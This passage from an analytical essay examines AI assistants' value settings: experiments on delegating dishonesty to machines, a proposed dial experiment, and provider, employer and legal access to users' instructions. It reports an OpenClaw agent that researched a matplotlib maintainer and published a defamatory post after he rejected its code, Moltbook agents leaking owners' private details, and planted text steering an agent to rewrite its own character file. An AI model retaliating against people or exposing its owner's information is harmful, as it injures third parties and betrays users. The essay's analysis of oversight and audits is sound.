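The two lines of research measured different kinds of conduct. Running the air conditioning is selfish and affects the other players but doesn't require lying, whereas over-reporting a die roll is dishonest but loses money only for the researchers.

The interfaces differed as well. A program for the air conditioning specifies what the car will do, whereas "maximize profit" doesn't specify how the machine will make money. Köbis and colleagues' rules were also explicit, and they led to much more honesty than the dial did, but still less than when people reported in person. Asking for a clear general rule therefore does not always improve conduct.

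Deciding in advance may also weaken temptation in the first case and scruples about lying in the second. A driver who is hot at every stop has ten chances to give in, and programming the car beforehand avoids them. A person who reports ten die rolls has to tell each lie personally, and setting a dial avoids that discomfort. This is a conjecture, but it fits both results.

Both results are hard to apply to an assistant that negotiates rent, because the most anyone could gain by lying about the die rolls was 25 cents. A tenant whose assistant invents a rival offer might save hundreds of dollars, at the expense of a landlord the tenant has met. The larger gain could encourage lying, but knowing the landlord could discourage it.

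### A car that shows its setting

The study that comes closest to testing visible value settings is a survey about imaginary self-driving cars. In *How virtue signalling makes us better*, Kopecky, Jirout Košová and colleagues (2022) asked 2,769 mostly Czech volunteers to choose between three types of car. One always protected its passengers, one minimised deaths, and one never swerved if that would kill somebody. Participants chose a car for themselves, first supposing that nobody could find out which type they had, then supposing that anyone could tell at a glance. They also said which type they would vote for in parliament if only one could be legal.

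| Choice | Chose the self-protective car in secret | Chose it when others could see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own car | 45.2% | 30.0% |
| Vote on the only legal type | 20.6% | 17.1% |

Of the people who privately wanted a self-protective car for themselves, 36% gave it up when others could see their choice. Only 32 people switched to a self-protective car.

In this study, making choices visible cut the share of selfish choices by a third when people set their own cars, but by only a sixth when they voted. One might expect visibility to change votes more, because a single vote rarely decides the outcome, whereas a setting usually takes effect. But the cars were imaginary, so people gave up nothing by being generous in either case.

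All the questions also appeared on one page, so participants could easily guess what the researchers were comparing. The survey did not ask about visibility when participants were choosing for their own child, where it might have been hardest to accept. When that choice was secret, 66.6% picked the self-protective car.

Kopecky and colleagues suggest that if owners may choose the setting, the law should require a visible mark on the car, such as a coloured stripe. They also want false marks to be illegal and technically difficult, to stop owners from displaying one setting and using another. A stripe would be a narrow form of disclosure, since it would tell pedestrians about the one setting that could get them killed and nothing else about the owner.

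### An experiment with a dial and three regimes

Researchers could combine these designs by having people set a working machine while varying who can find out:

1. Each participant sets the seven-position dial for a program that reports ten die rolls. Each point earns a dollar, and every dollar above the honest total comes out of a pool shared by 20 other people. The pool gives the cheating victims without letting them work out who cheated.
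2. In the private group, the software stores settings without names. In the disclosed group, five people who know the participant see the setting beside the participant's name. In the audited group, an auditor learns only whether the dial is at 4 or below, and cancels the extra money of anyone above that.
3. Half of each group sees the "accuracy" and "profit" labels, and half sees "honesty" and "cheating".
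4. Participants can then type one more instruction that no reader or auditor will see, such as "if in doubt, round up", so researchers should compare the program's reports as well as the dial positions.

A limit of 1 would make more sense morally, because any higher position involves some false reports. But a pass would then reveal the participant's exact setting, so the audit would be almost the same as disclosure.

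Both sides of the debate expect more honesty when the readers are people who lose from cheating. To test where the two sides differ, half the disclosed group should have readers who share the pool, and the other half should have readers who are teammates and get a cut of the participant's gains. Mill's argument implies that participants will be more honest with either kind of reader than in private, while Manin's suggests that they will turn the dial up when teammates are reading.

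An audit that permits positions 1 to 4 should change the choices of only those people who would otherwise go higher. Suppose that out of 100 users whose settings are private, 15 choose position 1, 35 choose 2 to 4, and 50 go higher. Out of 100 audited users, 15 should still choose position 1, and the other 85 should choose 2 to 4. If 30 choose position 1, the audit is also changing choices that it permits. If only 5 do, people may be treating the limit as permission to cheat a little.

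Comparing the labels "profit" and "cheating" would test how disclosure works. Choosing "profit" is easier to defend to a reader than choosing "cheating", so if disclosure works by making people justify themselves, it should change their settings more under the "cheating" label. If that label makes people with private settings almost as honest as people whose settings others can see, there is less reason to reveal anyone's settings.

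Engelmann and colleagues' results give an idea of the sample needed. Dial positions had a standard deviation of about 2.2, and relabelling moved the average by about 1.2 positions. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half that size between two groups, researchers would need:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2.2² / 0.6² ≈ 211 people per group

Testing whether the effect of visibility differs between the two labels would take about four times as many people, or roughly 840 per group. The test would need a group of that size for each of the two kinds of reader.

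### Changing the words instead of showing the settings

Relabelling the dial cut the share of people asking for all sixes by about a third. Making choices visible to others cut the share choosing a selfish car by about a third, though the studies are too different for the similarity to mean much. But the new labels worked without anyone having to show others their settings.

Regulators could also check labels without seeing anyone's settings, because every user of a product sees the same labels. They could forbid a "profit" dial whose upper positions allow lying, and require a separate question such as "May the assistant say things it knows are false?" People who wrote rules were more honest than people who used the dial, which suggests that this would help, although Engelmann and colleagues point out that the rules and the dial differed in too many ways to isolate the cause.

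Providers may not make such changes voluntarily. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview, Nils Köbis argues that the market often rewards AI systems for doing what users want, whether or not it is ethical. He calls for limits on vague instructions that state only a goal, especially in fields such as finance and healthcare.

Labels can't control what users write for themselves. A tenant might tell an assistant to "get the rent down, whatever it takes". The assistant could ask whether that includes inventing a rival offer and store the answer as a setting, so the tenant would have to explicitly approve the lie or rule it out.

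Plain wording would not stop everyone from telling a machine to cheat, since one in five people chose the far end of the dial even when it was labeled "maximize cheating". Some users might also avoid giving a dishonest instruction by choosing a machine that is already dishonest. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, people who could pick an agent by its past die-roll reports preferred dishonest ones, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine.

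Clear wording would make audits of such users more useful. Rahwan notes that a record of someone asking an AI to "maximize my profit" can't show whether the person had an innocent goal or was hinting that the AI should cheat. A recorded "yes" to the question about false statements would be much harder to explain away. But if applicants could read a landlord's free-text instructions, the landlord could still replace "mark down applicants from that part of town" with "choose people who will fit in".

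## How well settings predict behaviour, and behaviour reveals settings

An instruction to "choose people who will fit in" might lead one assistant to turn away many people and make no difference to another. Disclosure and audit both assume that a setting shows how an assistant will behave. Keeping settings private assumes that people who cannot read a setting will not find it out some other way. The best-documented test of the first assumption is the case of the OpenClaw agent that attacked a software maintainer in February 2026.

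### An agent told not to stand down

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library that people download about 130 million times a month. Coding agents had been submitting a lot of poor work, so the project required every new contribution to involve a human who understood the code. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change anyway. Willison (2026) notes that it was a minor speed improvement from a list of tasks for newcomers. Shambaugh rejected the change, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post about him.

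The post was about 1,100 words long. According to Shambaugh's own account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent went through his past work to accuse him of hypocrisy, searched the web for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. It called him insecure and prejudiced. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that about a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute took the agent's side.

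Six days later, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Most of the operator's messages to the agent were a few words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

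The operator also shared the agent's character file, which Shambaugh published in a follow-up on The Shamblog. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not "stand down" when it was right. It prohibited being an asshole or leaking private information and allowed everything else, but it contained no instruction to attack anyone.

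Shambaugh gave his own odds on who was responsible:

| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent wrote and published the attack on its own | 75% | The long posts came too quickly for a person to have written them by hand |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, waited six days and has shown no activity logs |
| A person wrote it while posing as an agent | 5% | One study estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents |

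An earlier Shamblog post also found that the agent worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in. These odds are the victim's judgement, and the operator could have made up the whole account, including the file.

Even if the agent acted alone, it may have written some of its own instructions, as OpenClaw encourages agents to do. The operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down appeared. Shambaugh thinks the operator wrote some of the file, including the spelling mistakes, and the agent added the rest. An outsider could also have influenced the file, since *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that planted text can steer an agent into editing its own character file.

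### What disclosure or an audit would have caught

If Shambaugh had read the file before closing the request, he might have expected an argument but probably not a personal attack, because he was struck most by how ordinary the file was.

Even if combative files make attacks more likely, they are a poor warning when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 agents will attack somebody, and 90 of those 100 have a combative line in their files, but so do 10% of the other 99,900. A reader who treats every combative file as a warning will suspect 10,080 agents (90 + 9,990), and fewer than 1% of them will attack anyone.

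An audit for forbidden instructions would have passed MJ Rathbun's file, and attestation could have confirmed that the agent had loaded it. An audit for missing safeguards would have done better, because the file lacked OpenClaw's standard instructions to be careful with anything public and, when in doubt, to ask before acting externally. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard file as it stood in April 2026.

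But the operator was telling the agent in chat not to ask, so those lines might not have helped. The program could have held back any post about a named person until the operator approved it, which would have been much more reliable. An auditor therefore needs to know what an agent can do without permission, as well as the values in its file.

It is also unclear who could have carried out the audit. OpenClaw includes the character file in the instructions it sends to the model, so each model provider presumably received the file but saw only part of what the agent did. An audit before the agent started work would have missed any later edits. After the attack, Shambaugh asked to see the file's history. A dated record of every change might have shown who wrote "Don't stand down", but a sealed copy from that day would not have.

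### The same words in different assistants

Character files affect how agents behave. Wilson and colleagues ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Five used the same model and differed only in their character files. The agent designed to rarely speak averaged 9 words per post or comment, and the one designed to explain things averaged 261. An agent designed to argue used about 33 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, three times as many as the agent with the standard file.

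Length also varied with the model. Among agents with the same standard file, one running on Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 216 words and one on GPT 5.4 averaged 96. Some behaviour was hard to predict from the agents' instructions. One agent was told to check every action for accuracy and safety, and kept no memory between sessions, yet it posted in 11 of the site's communities, more than any other agent.

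The study had only one agent of each kind, and the message that started each session reminded the agents that had special characters to follow their files. It also measured style, which may be easier to control than how an agent treats someone who rejects its code.

To test values, researchers have to decide which actions express which value. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, did this for 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. For each request, they had language models write actions expressing ten values, such as security or tradition, and turned these actions into four-option multiple-choice questions. Four models told to pick the action that best matched a given value were right 88.7% of the time. They did slightly worse when told to act as a person who held that value.

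An accuracy of 88.7% is good for a single choice, but assistants make many. If the errors are independent, an assistant has about a 30% chance (0.887¹⁰) of getting ten choices in a row right.

Asking models about their own values was a much worse way to predict their behaviour. Across ten models, answers to a standard values questionnaire had an average correlation of 0.32 with the choices the models made when nobody had assigned them a value. For the 47 people who took both tests, it was 0.41.

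Expressing a value throughout a conversation seems to be harder for models. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, created about 1,200 simulated people, each with the values of a real respondent to an international survey and details such as their age, job and religion. They had these simulated people debate topics such as water limits for farmers. In the first two conversations, only 32% to 45% clearly expressed the assigned values, depending on the model. Between 2% and 6% changed noticeably after that.

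When the researchers removed the personal details for 82 of the simulated people, the share rose to 71% with GPT-4o and 68% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of this improvement may be because the smaller group had a different mix of values. Both models are now old, and another language model did the judging, so current assistants may do better.

Still, the personal details in a real configuration might make an assistant less faithful to the user's values. Agents told to be persuasive were the most likely to stray, with three to five times the odds of the comparison group. This is a particular problem for anyone using an assistant's settings to predict how it will negotiate.

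An assistant can favour some values over others even when its user has set none. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) notes that agents without an assigned character still act on values they picked up in training. Companies also give assistants standing instructions, called system prompts, that outsiders usually can't read. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) argues that this makes it harder to judge whose values an assistant reflects. For example, a rental applicant could read every instruction a landlord had given an assistant and still not see one from the software company telling it to prefer tenants with long credit histories.

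### Agents that resemble their owners

Moltbook publicly links agents to their owners' Twitter accounts. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used these links to compare 10,659 agents with their owners on 43 features of their writing, covering topics, values, mood and style. On 37 of these features, owners who scored higher tended to have agents that scored higher. Agents resembled their own owners more than randomly assigned ones, so common topics on Moltbook, such as AI and cryptocurrency, don't fully explain the resemblance.

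But the resemblance was weak. The median correlation between agents and their owners was 0.067 across all features and 0.043 for values, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that agents and owners rank in exactly the same order. If scores followed a bell curve, someone who knew whether an owner was in the top or bottom half could guess the agent's half correctly about 51% of the time at the median correlation for values. The strongest correlation, 0.174 for the use of capital letters, would raise this to about 56%.

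The true resemblance may be stronger, because the researchers had at most ten tweets per owner, and half the agents had made no more than two posts. They cite earlier work in which even the same person's writing style correlated at only about 0.10 to 0.15 across platforms. They also measured most values crudely, by counting words. The list for authority includes "command" and "rule", which programmers often use in other senses. Among the 29 pairs in which both owner and agent expressed clear political views, the correlation was 0.676, but this group is too small and unusual to tell us much about the other pairs.

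Luo and colleagues think agents pick up their owners' habits through everyday use, even when owners don't write them into the settings. About half the agents had no public profile text, and in this group 33 of the 37 features still showed a resemblance between agents and owners. But agents write their own profile text, and the researchers never saw the character files, so an agent without a profile could still have a long file full of its owner's opinions. Pairs that were similar in one respect tended to be similar in others, which is consistent with either gradual learning or a detailed file.

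The researchers say the influence must run from owner to agent because the owners' tweets came first. But they collected each owner's latest tweets on 7 February, more than a week after agents had started posting, so the tweets may not have come first for every pair.

What the agents revealed is more worrying for privacy than how they wrote. About a third of them (34.6%) published at least one piece of sensitive information about their owner that wasn't in the owner's public profile. This was most often about the owner's work (27.3% of agents) or location (12.1%), and less often about finances (4.0%) or health (1.0%). One owner had posted only nine tweets, mostly about technology, but the agent wrote about the owner's legal and financial troubles and a child's medical condition.

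A language model identified these disclosures, and people who checked a sample of the ones it was confident about rejected 12%. Nobody asked the owners whether the information was true or whether they had wanted it published. Agents that resembled their owners more closely were slightly more likely to reveal something, by 1.3 percentage points for each standard deviation of resemblance. The character files were already hidden from the public, so a rule that kept settings private would not have prevented these disclosures.

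### Working out a setting from conduct

The offers an assistant refuses can reveal the highest rent its user will pay, and its behaviour can also reveal broader values. In *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026), people watched a simulated agent and tried to rank the seven values that guided it. The researchers concluded from the answers that the agent's behaviour reflected its settings.

An online grocer could do something similar with its customers' orders. Suppose 5% of customers have told their assistants to buy only halal food, and these assistants never order pork. The other assistants include pork in one order out of five. The chance that one of them goes ten orders without pork is 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107. After ten orders without pork, the probability that a customer has set the halal instruction is:

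0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.107) = 33%

After 20 such orders, it is 82%. In practice the grocer would also have to rule out vegetarians, which it could do by checking whether the customer buys other meat.

People who do their own shopping also reveal their habits, but an assistant that follows an instruction every time makes the pattern clearer. If an assistant sometimes ignores its settings, they are harder to infer from its behaviour, so the unreliability that makes disclosed settings misleading also gives private ones some protection.

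Chats can also reveal values. In Yun, Su and Wang's *AI and My Values* (2026), 20 people texted a chatbot for a month, and a language model then predicted their answers to a 57-question survey of values. The predictions matched people's answers moderately well, but the model tended to overestimate how much they valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition. By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values.

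This doesn't show that the model was accurate, because people can feel understood when they aren't. But it suggests that people may trust an AI's guess about someone even when it is partly wrong. An employer who couldn't read a devout employee's settings might rely on a profile that understated how religious the employee was.

### Limits on guessing, and tests of conduct

A private regime therefore needs to limit what others may infer about users, as well as who may see their settings. The grocer needs a customer's past orders to handle refunds and restock its shelves, but it doesn't need to label the customer by religion. This limit would be hard to enforce, because customers would rarely know that the grocer had inferred their religion. Luo and colleagues suggest that when owners mark information as private, agents could use it for tasks but keep it out of anything public. This would reduce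 leaks like those on Moltbook, but it wouldn't hide a pattern in someone's shopping.

If settings were disclosed, readers would also need to know which model an assistant runs on, what it can do without approval and when its settings last changed. Otherwise, reassuring wording could lead people to trust an assistant too much, and blunt wording could count against a user whose assistant has never harmed anyone. If rental applicants are entitled to know how a landlord uses power over them, they might learn more from a record of whom the landlord's assistant rejected than from its instructions.

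Auditors could put an assistant through invented negotiations in which lying would help it. If it tells no lies in 300 independent tests, they can be 95% confident that it lies in fewer than about 1% of such negotiations. This holds for real negotiations only if the assistant behaves the same way in them and its model, settings and memory don't change. MJ Rathbun's operator kept switching models, so an auditor would have had to test each one.

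Tests also tend to miss rare behaviour. If an agent attacks someone after one in 1,000 rejections, the chance of seeing an attack in 300 tests is only 26%. So auditors would also have to look at what assistants do in real use. They could start with messages to outsiders, since the recipients already have these messages and can complain.

In MJ Rathbun's case, the attack was public from the start, but nobody could tell who was running the agent. Shambaugh wanted rules that would make agents identifiable and their operators traceable and liable. Without such rules, an auditor could have shown that the agent had behaved badly but would not have known whose settings to examine.

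## Who can see users' settings now, and what the law allows

Most people who deal with someone else's AI assistant today can't see its settings. The people MJ Rathbun dealt with, for example, could read its posts but not its character file. Providers and employers can usually see much more. Providers store most users' settings, and an employer that supplies an account can often read what its staff put in it.

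### What providers store and review

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, covers custom instructions, chats and uploaded files. OpenAI may monitor what users submit for signs of misuse. It may also share their data with authorities or other third parties, for example if it decides in its "sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. When users delete something, OpenAI normally removes it within 30 days, but may keep it longer for legal, security or safety reasons.

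OpenAI says that when a user edits their custom instructions, earlier versions stay in the chat history until the user clears the chats they applied to. The company also uses custom instructions to improve its models unless the user opts out, and the model may pass relevant details from them to plug-in developers.

A general revision of Anthropic's consumer privacy policy took effect on 8 July, according to the company's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026). *Anthropic Privacy Policy* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, records a further version dated 10 September that mainly changed the terms for South Korea.

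Anthropic's undated help page *Is my data used for model training?* deals with settings more directly. If users allow training on their chats, Anthropic may also use their "custom styles or conversation preferences". It may use chats that its systems flag for safety review even if the user has refused training. When a user rates a response with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation and the preferences for up to five years, though it removes the link to the user's identity before using them. If a user's preferences mention a religious diet, rating a recipe could therefore leave a record of that instruction for up to five years.

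Anthropic is more cautious about what Claude infers. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), since 25 August 2026 Claude's memory has excluded topics such as health or beliefs unless the user chooses to include them. This option applies to memory, so it wouldn't stop a user from writing the same facts in the instructions.

### What an employer can read

Employers using Claude's Enterprise plan can now read their employees' value settings directly. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) date this feature, which is still in beta, to 15 October. It works as follows:

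1. The person in charge of the company's account turns on the Compliance API, a channel through which other software can collect records.
2. That person creates an access key with permission to read user data.
3. Software with the key requests the instructions that members of the organisation have saved.
4. Claude's servers return each member's email address and the full text of their instructions, up to 100 people at a time.

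A company with 5,000 staff could collect everyone's instructions in about 50 requests. Anthropic's *List organizations, users, roles, groups, and settings* explains that the list normally leaves out people who have saved nothing, but the employer can include them and see who left the page blank. The instructions belong to the user's account, so if someone is in two organisations, both get the same text. A consultant's instructions for one client could therefore reach another client.

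Companies mostly want this access for lawsuits, security and regulatory checks. But a café chain could also use it to find the waiter in the earlier example, who had told an assistant to help organise a union. According to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*, public sector organisations on the Enterprise plan can't use the feature, so for now it is mainly for private employers.

OpenAI gives employers extensive access to chats. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a change in OpenAI's enterprise terms on 28 May. The old version said that within an organisation only users could view their own conversations, while the new one lets administrators view, export and delete them. The old wording had arguably been misleading for some time. When OpenAI launched its own compliance tool in 2024, VentureBeat's *OpenAI gives more control over ChatGPT Enterprise* reported that employers would get records of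 conversations and of ChatGPT's memory.

OpenAI's undated *Compliance API documentation* says that an employer's authorised staff can retrieve messages even from chats locked with a PIN. OpenAI keeps the logs for 30 days, but an employer can download them continuously and store them for as long as its own policies allow.

OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, also undated, lists chats, files and activity records among the data an administrator may access. It doesn't mention custom instructions, although old ones might turn up in the chat history. It also warns that an employer can later take control of an account someone set up independently, if the employer claims the email domain. OpenAI advises people to use a personal account for anything they want to keep from their employer.

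Google Workspace accounts give employers similar control over chats. Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off* gives a default storage period of 18 months, which an administrator can change to 3 or 36 months, or turn off. In June 2026, Google also began letting employers place legal holds on Gemini app data, which preserve the data even if a user tries to delete it (Google, 2026).

### What parents and colleagues see

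Parents who link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's can see much less. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, another undated page, says they cannot read the teenager's chats. They can set quiet hours and decide whether ChatGPT uses its saved memories, but the page does not list custom instructions among the settings they control. OpenAI may alert them to a serious safety concern, such as self-harm, without sending the conversation. A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, though the parent will find out.

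Meta shows parents a list of the general topics their teenagers discuss with AI, according to its *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (April 2026). The list has at most ten topics from the past seven days, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. If a teenager asks how to code a website, the parent may see "Technology" with every sub-topic it could cover, so the parent can't tell which one came up.

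ChatGPT therefore gives a 15-year-old more privacy from a parent than it gives an employee from an employer. The companies seem to treat a teenager's account as belonging to the teenager, but a work account as belonging to the employer.

Colleagues who receive a shared ChatGPT link don't see the sender's custom instructions. OpenAI's *Managing data sharing and privacy in ChatGPT Business* says that tasks shared within a company also leave out the creator's instructions and memories.

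People who want to keep their settings from all these readers can run both an agent such as OpenClaw and its model on their own computer. No provider then receives the character file, though police with a warrant could still take it from the computer.

### When settings count as beliefs in European law

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans organisations from processing personal data that reveals a person's political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The most relevant exception is the person's explicit consent.

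Whether this ban covers a value configuration depends on what the configuration contains. The ban doesn't cover an instruction like "Use fewer emoji". "Keep Friday evenings free for Shabbat" reveals a religion, and "Never buy from companies that fund anti-abortion campaigns" reveals a political opinion. "Avoid firms with bad labour records" is harder to classify, since people might write it out of political conviction, moral belief or dislike of a particular company. Philosophical beliefs can include everyday ethics. In 2020, a British employment tribunal accepted ethical veganism as a philosophical belief, though it was applying equality law.

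The EU's Court of Justice interprets Article 9 broadly. In a 2023 case about Meta's tracking of users, it held that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company set out to collect it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. Free-text instructions can easily mix the two, so a provider that doesn't know which of its users have mentioned their religion would be wise to treat all their instructions as sensitive.

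OpenAI says it follows custom instructions because this is necessary to perform its contract with the user. That is a valid ground for processing ordinary data, but contracts are not among the exceptions in Article 9, so OpenAI would need another ground for the instruction about Shabbat. The user clearly wants ChatGPT to follow it, but typing it into a box may not amount to explicit consent.

An employer would find it even harder to justify reading the same instruction. European data protection authorities doubt that employees can usually consent freely, because they might lose their jobs if they refuse. A company in Berlin that used the new Claude feature to collect all its employees' instructions would therefore need an exception other than consent, such as a specific duty under employment law. Routinely collecting instructions in case they prove useful would probably be unlawful whenever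 they revealed beliefs.

A 2022 judgment from the same court suggests how EU law might treat public disclosure of users' settings. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of this information online, including partners' names. The court held that a partner's name can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, and that publishing such names went further than was needed to prevent corruption. It also rejected the argument that the public should check the declarations because the commission lacked the resources to check them all. By the same reasoning, a law that published everyone's settings would be much harder to defend than one that let an authority check them.

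The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal or household activities, so it gives users little protection from a partner who picks up their phone.

### What courts and police can obtain

The broadest court orders about AI records so far have concerned chats. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. That duty ended in September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A second judge upheld that order in January 2026. The publishers wanted to know whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, so users' settings were not the target.

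Bradley Heppner, a fraud defendant, used Claude to prepare documents about his case. He argued that the rules protecting communications with lawyers and trial preparation covered the documents, but Judge Jed Rakoff ruled against him in February 2026. Rakoff reasoned partly that Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy warned users that the company might disclose their data to the authorities.

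In the same month, a federal court in Michigan refused to order a woman representing herself to hand over records of how she had used ChatGPT to prepare her lawsuit, treating ChatGPT as a tool for her own work. The two decisions suggest different answers about whether trial preparation done with an AI is protected, but few value settings concern trial preparation. If a rejected applicant sued a landlord for discrimination, the instructions that the landlord's assistant followed would be relevant evidence, and these rulings give no obvious reason to withhold them.

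Police can also seek a user's data from the provider. Forbes reported in October 2025 on the first known US warrant ordering OpenAI to hand over data about a ChatGPT user, as part of a child abuse investigation. A warrant for everything in an account would presumably cover saved instructions.

Anthropic has since broadened the terms under which it can share users' data. The policy that took effect in July allows sharing when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm or enforce its terms, among other reasons. According to ConductAtlas's comparison, the previous version already allowed disclosure to protect health and safety, but it linked disclosures to regulators more closely with legal requirements and official requests. Judges who follow Rakoff may therefore conclude even more readily that Claude's users have no expectation of confidentiality.

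### When officials ask for a list

US courts haven't ruled on whether a regulator can demand every user's settings if it promises to keep them secret. But the Supreme Court has decided three cases about other lists that people didn't want to share.

| Case | What the state sought | Who would see it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) | Names of a civil rights group's ordinary members | State officials | The group could refuse |
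| *Doe v. Reed* (2010) | Names of people who signed a referendum petition | Anyone who asked | Disclosure was generally lawful |
| *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) | Names of charities' major donors | The state attorney general's office, in confidence | The demand was unlawful for all charities |

In the first case, the NAACP showed that members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. Alabama argued that private citizens, not the state, had done this. The court replied that the state's demand would expose members to that harm, and found that Alabama did not have a good enough reason for wanting the names.

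*Doe v. Reed* began when people in Washington State petitioned for a vote on a law that gave more rights to same-sex couples. Some of them feared harassment if their names were released. The justices held, eight to one, that states may generally release petition signatures because this helps people catch forgeries and mistakes. Signers could still claim an exemption if they showed a reasonable probability of threats or reprisals. Justice Scalia went further, in an opinion that reads much like Mill. He recalled America's long history of open voting and argued that standing up publicly for one's political acts fosters "civic courage".

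*Bonta* matters most for audits because California wasn't trying to publish anything. It required charities to give the attorney general a tax form listing their major donors, for use in detecting fraud. About 60,000 charities renewed their registration each year. The Supreme Court struck the rule down by six votes to three, for reasons that would also apply to a collection of users' settings:

1. A demand for names can discourage people from supporting a cause even if only officials will see them.
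2. Donors had reason to doubt the promise of secrecy, because California had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the forms on its website.
3. A state must therefore fit its demand closely to its need, even if it has a good purpose.
4. California had hardly ever used the forms to start or advance an investigation, and it could have asked for them when it suspected a particular charity.

Justice Sotomayor objected in her dissent that most donors had shown no sign of fear, and many were happy for people to know about their gifts. She would have protected only the charities that could show a real risk, while the majority struck down the rule for everyone.

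If courts treat settings like donor lists, a law requiring providers to send regulators a sealed copy of every configuration would probably fail. A demand for one landlord's file after a complaint would have a much better chance. An audit that reveals only whether a setting is within a limit would too, because it gives officials no information about a user's beliefs. However, *Bonta* protects the freedom to join and support groups, which most instructions to an assistant don't involve. An instruction such as "Invent a rival offer if you need to" is more like a company's instructions to its sales staff, which regulators can often inspect.

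The court returned to donor lists in 2026, in a case brought by First Choice Women's Resource Centers, which runs Christian pregnancy centres. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed records that included the identities of the group's donors. The justices held that the group could challenge the subpoena in federal court without waiting for a state court to enforce it, because the demand itself could deter donors. They did not decide whether the state could eventually have the names. An organisation facing a demand for its members' settings might likewise be able to go to court early.

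In an older case about employment, *Shelton v. Tucker* (1960), the US Supreme Court struck down an Arkansas law that made teachers list every organisation they had joined or regularly supported in the past five years. Arkansas could ask about teachers' fitness for the job, but the law also made them disclose churches, parties and clubs that had no bearing on it. A public school that asked to see all of its teachers' AI instructions would face the same objection. The objection would not apply to a private employer, because the First Amendment restricts only governments.

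### What AI laws require

No EU or US AI law in force in December 2026 appears to require anyone to disclose or log users' value settings as such. The main laws cover what companies build and how they deploy it.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people dealing directly with an AI system know that it is one, unless this is obvious. The landlord in the lease negotiation should therefore learn that a machine is writing the emails, but not what the tenant told it. The Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, require the systems to log events automatically and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These logs might include a user's instructions, but the Act doesn't require this. The EU has moved to postpone most of these stricter rules until December 2027. The high-risk rules don't specifically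 cover choosing private tenants, and people who use an assistant for purely personal purposes don't count as deployers.

Two California laws in force since 1 January 2026 require AI companies to publish safety information, but neither covers what users ask their assistants to value. One requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and the other requires operators of companion chatbots to publish how they respond to users who talk about suicide.

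A federal order from July 2025 distinguishes providers' values from users' values more explicitly. Under it, US agencies may buy only language models whose developers have not deliberately built in partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user has asked for those judgements or can readily see them. Companies can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as their system prompts, but they don't have to disclose their users' instructions.

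The GDPR comes closer to giving people a right to know how somebody's assistant has been set. That right applies when a machine alone makes a decision that seriously affects a person. In the leading case, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in February 2025, an Austrian phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles that the system had actually applied to her data. If the company claimed that this would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the authority or court handling the case, which would decide how much she could see.

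A landlord in the EU whose assistant rejects applicants without human involvement would probably have to explain those decisions in the same way. If the assistant marks down people from one part of town, the landlord should disclose that, but needn't hand over the rest of the file. This might apply even if the landlord looks briefly at the ranking before accepting it. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the court held that producing a score can count as an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. The GDPR also requires organisations to tell people, without being asked, that a machine is making such decisions. If a landlord ignores this duty, applicants still won't know that a machine ranked them.
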